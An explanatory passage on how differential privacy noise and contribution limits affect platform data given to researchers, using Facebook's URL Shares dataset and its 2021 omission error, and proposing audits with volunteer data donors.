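Differential privacy limits what published counts reveal about any one person by adding random noise to each count. Under a privacy budget, usually written ε, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With a budget of 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so the result reveals very little about whether that person's data was included. A smaller budget gives more privacy but requires more noise.

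To hide one person, the platform must also limit how many impressions it counts for her. With a limit of 10 and a budget of 0.1, the most common method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero:

scale = 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100

standard deviation = √2 × 100 ≈ 141

The noise is equally large for every count, so it matters most for small ones.

| True number of impressions | Standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the count | Chance that the published count is wrong by more than a fifth |
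|---|---|---|
| 100 | 141% | 82% |
| 300 | 47% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.5% | Almost zero |

Noise would barely affect a national test of the scam claim. On the imaginary platform, older people received 600,000 synthetic scam impressions, and noise of 141 would be about 0.02 percent of that. But if the researcher compared two groups in one city, with true counts of 300 and 100, the published figure for the second group would be negative about 18 percent of the time, and the ratio between the groups would be meaningless. Noise therefore makes targeting hardest to prove for minorities, who also have the most to fear from a leak.

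The limit of 10 can distort the results more than the noise does. Suppose the older users' 600,000 impressions all went to 10,000 people who saw sixty ads each, while no younger user saw more than ten. The platform would count only 100,000 impressions for the older group but all 2.4 million for the younger. The per-user exposure ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.17, because most of the ads shown to the most heavily targeted people would not be counted. Raising the limit to 60 would increase the noise to about 850, still only 0.14 percent of 600,000. For a large group, a higher limit is worth the extra noise.

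Asking for too much detail also adds noise. If each person can contribute at most ten impressions over 90 days, the noise in each daily count has a standard deviation of 141. Adding up the 90 daily counts raises it to about 1,340, whereas a single published total for the whole period would keep it at 141. The researcher should decide which totals she needs before the platform adds the noise.

### Facebook's URL dataset

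Facebook used differential privacy on a very large scale in the dataset that Meta now lists as URL Shares. In 2018 it agreed to share data on web links through Social Science One, a group led by political scientist Gary King and law professor Nathaniel Persily. Disputes over privacy delayed the main release until February 2020. The dataset covered about 38 million links, with views, clicks and shares broken down by month, country, age band and sex, and in the United States also by users' estimated political leaning.

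The noise in the view counts had a standard deviation of about 2,200 for each combination of link, month and group. If 300 German women over 65 had seen a link in a given month, a researcher could learn almost nothing about them from the published figure. Pooling links helped, because random errors partly cancel out. For 10,000 links with 300 such views each, the true total is 3 million and the noise is about 220,000, or 7 percent. Researchers could therefore compare the kinds of links that different age groups saw, but could not track one false story within a small group.

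In September 2021 Facebook told the researchers that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leaning it could not estimate. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the dataset did not match the company's public report on its most viewed content. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. By then, academics had had access to the faulty data for about a year and a half.

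The omission could have completely hidden a difference between age groups. Suppose that everyone sees the same number of posts, and that synthetic political posts make up 0.4 percent of what people with an estimated leaning see and 0.1 percent of what everyone else sees. If 80 percent of older users and 30 percent of younger ones have an estimated leaning, the true shares are 0.34 percent for older users and 0.19 percent for younger ones, a ratio of 1.8. If the data left out people without an estimated leaning, both shares would appear to be 0.4 percent and the ratio would be 1. Unlike random noise, this error would not shrink as a researcher added more links.

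### When the platform chooses the data

Facebook had strong commercial reasons to avoid the URL error, which embarrassed the company and wasted academics' time. A platform that wanted to mislead researchers could leave a gap that is harder to notice than the loss of half a country's users. It could leave out ads that it removed within an hour, or the accounts that saw the most scams, and describe the data as complete.

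The DSA only partly deals with this danger. Platforms write their own data catalogues and suggest the conditions of access, though regulators don't have to follow those suggestions. Even after a regulator orders disclosure, the platform extracts the records. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election studies, called their arrangement "independence by permission" because the academics depended on what Meta's staff told them about its systems.

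One check is to compare figures from separate sources, as Giglietto did. Another is to use data donors, volunteers who record their own feeds on their phones and let an auditor look for the same impressions in the platform's log. If the donors record 1,000 impressions and all are in the log, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 0.3 percent of comparable impressions are missing. If 125 are missing, the log has a serious gap. The same share of videos, one in eight, was missing when Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tested TikTok's API. Few of the heaviest scam viewers are likely to volunteer, so this check could miss a gap that affects only them.

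The auditor needs individual records to do this, because nobody can find one volunteer's impressions in noisy totals. A workable arrangement would let an independent auditor check the raw log in a secure environment, with the volunteers' consent, and give other researchers only the protected totals. Researchers would then have to trust the auditor, but not the company whose advertising they are investigating.
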